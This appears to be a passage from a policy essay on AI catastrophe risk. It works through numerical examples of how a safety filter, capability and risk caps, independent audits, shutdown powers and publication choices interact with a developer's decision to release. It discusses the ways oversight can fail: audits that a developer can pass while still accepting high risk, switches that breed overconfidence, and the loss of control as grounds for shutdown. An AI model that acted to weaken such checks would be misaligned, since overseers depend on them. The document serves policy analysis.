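A cap on deployment can lower the risk in both cases. Suppose the developer may serve only a fifth of its planned customers, and the risk is proportional to the number of customers. The chance of catastrophe after release is then 0.4%, and total risk is 0.36%, below the initial 0.8% in the 20% case. However, four-fifths of the customers go without the system, and the cap does little if a single user could cause the whole catastrophe.

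Capping capability means losing whatever good the stronger system would have done. A rule that measures capability badly may also block a safe system and let a dangerous one through. Governments can make a cap easier to enforce by controlling access to the largest computing clusters, and developers can make their models harder to steal. Guest and colleagues recommend both measures because these reduce the number of organisations that could push society into the valley on their own, but they warn that restricting computing power could concentrate power in fewer hands.

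California's recommendations include a cap of this kind. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The limit would restrict one route to greater capability, but developers could still use safety gains to justify more powerful systems designed by people.

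A limit on risk is more flexible than a limit on capability, but it can let the developer trade the safety gain for more capability. Suppose the regulator forbids any release with more than a 3% chance of catastrophe. Without the filter, the system's risk is 4%, so the developer can't release it. With the filter, the developer can add capability until the risk reaches 3%, as developers did under the monthly danger limit in Gan's model. The regulator can keep this stronger system off the market by lowering the limit to 2% once the filter is available.

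Tightening the limit in this way punishes developers for inventing good safeguards. They might then delay their safety research or keep quiet about the results. The regulator could avoid this by publishing a schedule of falling limits in advance, but it would have to guess how quickly safety techniques will improve. If the limits are too high, developers can still offset the safety gain with more deployment, and if they are too low, useful systems have to wait until someone works out how to build the safeguards they need.

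### Correcting false confidence

An outside audit helps when the developer has misjudged the filter. Suppose the developer believes the remaining risk is 2% but it is actually 3%. At a 90% chance of release, total risk in the 60% case is 2.7%, compared with 2.4% without the filter. If an auditor finds the mistake and the chance of release falls below 80%, total risk drops below 2.4%.

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has obeyed the state's AI safety law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This could expose a company that breaks its own safety framework. But if the framework allows a 3% risk, a company can follow it, pass the audit and still be in the valley. A yearly audit is also slow for an industry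 in which OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1.

Under the Illinois law, as passed by the General Assembly, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. This helps outside testers, because a developer can have them test a system before the duties that come with deployment begin.

California has so far regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, under two laws from September 2026, auditors will have to register and avoid conflicts of interest, and can seek a government credential. If a company is sued over harm from its model, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That rewards companies for being audited, but it could also lead them to accept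 more risk. If liability had raised the developer's loss from 97 to 297 and an audit halved that increase, the developer's limit would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. California's expert panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2027, New York will also require large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

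These arrangements take time and money, and auditors need access to secrets that competitors or criminals would like to steal. Policymakers must also choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones may leave people exposed. It defends California's existing approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. For the filter, checking the developer's claims would reveal the mistaken 2%, but it would not stop a well-informed developer from deciding that 2% was good enough.

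### Keeping the ability to withdraw a system

If the developer keeps the system on its own computers, it can switch off access when the filter fails, which limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely. Suppose half of all possible catastrophes would give enough warning for a shutdown. The chance that a released system causes a catastrophe then falls from 4% to 2% without the filter and from 2% to 1% with it. The filter still doubles the overall risk if it makes release four times as likely.

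An off switch can also make the mistake more likely, because a developer or regulator that trusts it may approve a release they would otherwise have refused. If the chance of release doubles, this switch provides no net benefit. An assessor should therefore apply the same test to an off switch as to the filter.

California's proposal would let the state order a shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and a court would review it afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The state does not have this power yet. A false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the system, so officials may hesitate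 when speed matters. Keeping a system under central control also prevents anyone else from having a copy, which makes independent research harder and leaves users dependent on one company.

### What researchers can decide for themselves

Researchers usually can't license a developer or cap its models, but they can choose which system to make safer first. Suppose the team has time to fit its filter to only one of two systems. The first is already in use and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The second is the system from the 20% case. Halving the danger of the first lowers overall risk by half a percentage point, because a system already in use can't become more likely to be released. Fitting the filter to the second raises overall risk by a full point, so the first is the better choice even though it is less dangerous.

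If the team always chooses that way, it may only do work that the company would have done anyway. Safeguards for more powerful systems can take years to develop, and if nobody starts until those systems are in use, there may be nothing ready to protect people from them.

The team must also decide whether to publish the filter. If the developer is in the 60% case, publishing lowers total risk from 2.4% to 1.8%. If the developer is in the 20% case, publishing raises it from 0.8% to 1.8%. When the team can't tell which case applies, publishing gives the lower expected risk if the 60% case is more than 62.5% likely. But if a rival already runs a similar system at 4% risk and would adopt the filter, publishing lowers the combined risk in both cases.

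The team can sometimes avoid this choice by sharing the filter selectively, either with companies whose systems are already in use or only with people who work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest considering the second option for findings that could also speed up dangerous capabilities, and mention the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible channels. They add that secrecy will often be the wrong choice, because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes a finding harder to check and build on. A filter that few people have examined is also more likely to have a flaw that leaves the real risk at 3%. Once a company has the filter, the team has little control over which systems it is used on.

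The way the team describes its result affects the response, whatever it publishes. "Our filter halves the risk" and "a 2% chance of catastrophe remains" are both true, but a company's leaders can use only the second to judge whether the system is within society's limit. The team could state which hazards and models the filter covers, as Guest and colleagues ask, and also name the attacks it tried and say how many attempts each attacker made. Guest and colleagues also want critics to look for faults in a project's claim that it reduces risk.

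Publishing the filter's weaknesses also carries risks. A list of untested attacks would give malicious users a place to start, so the team may want to share the details with developers before publishing them. A company that reads only about the filter's failures might also release the system without it, leaving the risk at 4% when even an imperfect filter could have halved it. The team can make this less likely by reporting what the filter achieves as precisely as what it misses, and by saying that the filter is worth adding to a system already in use but does not by itself justify releasing one that the developer was holding back.
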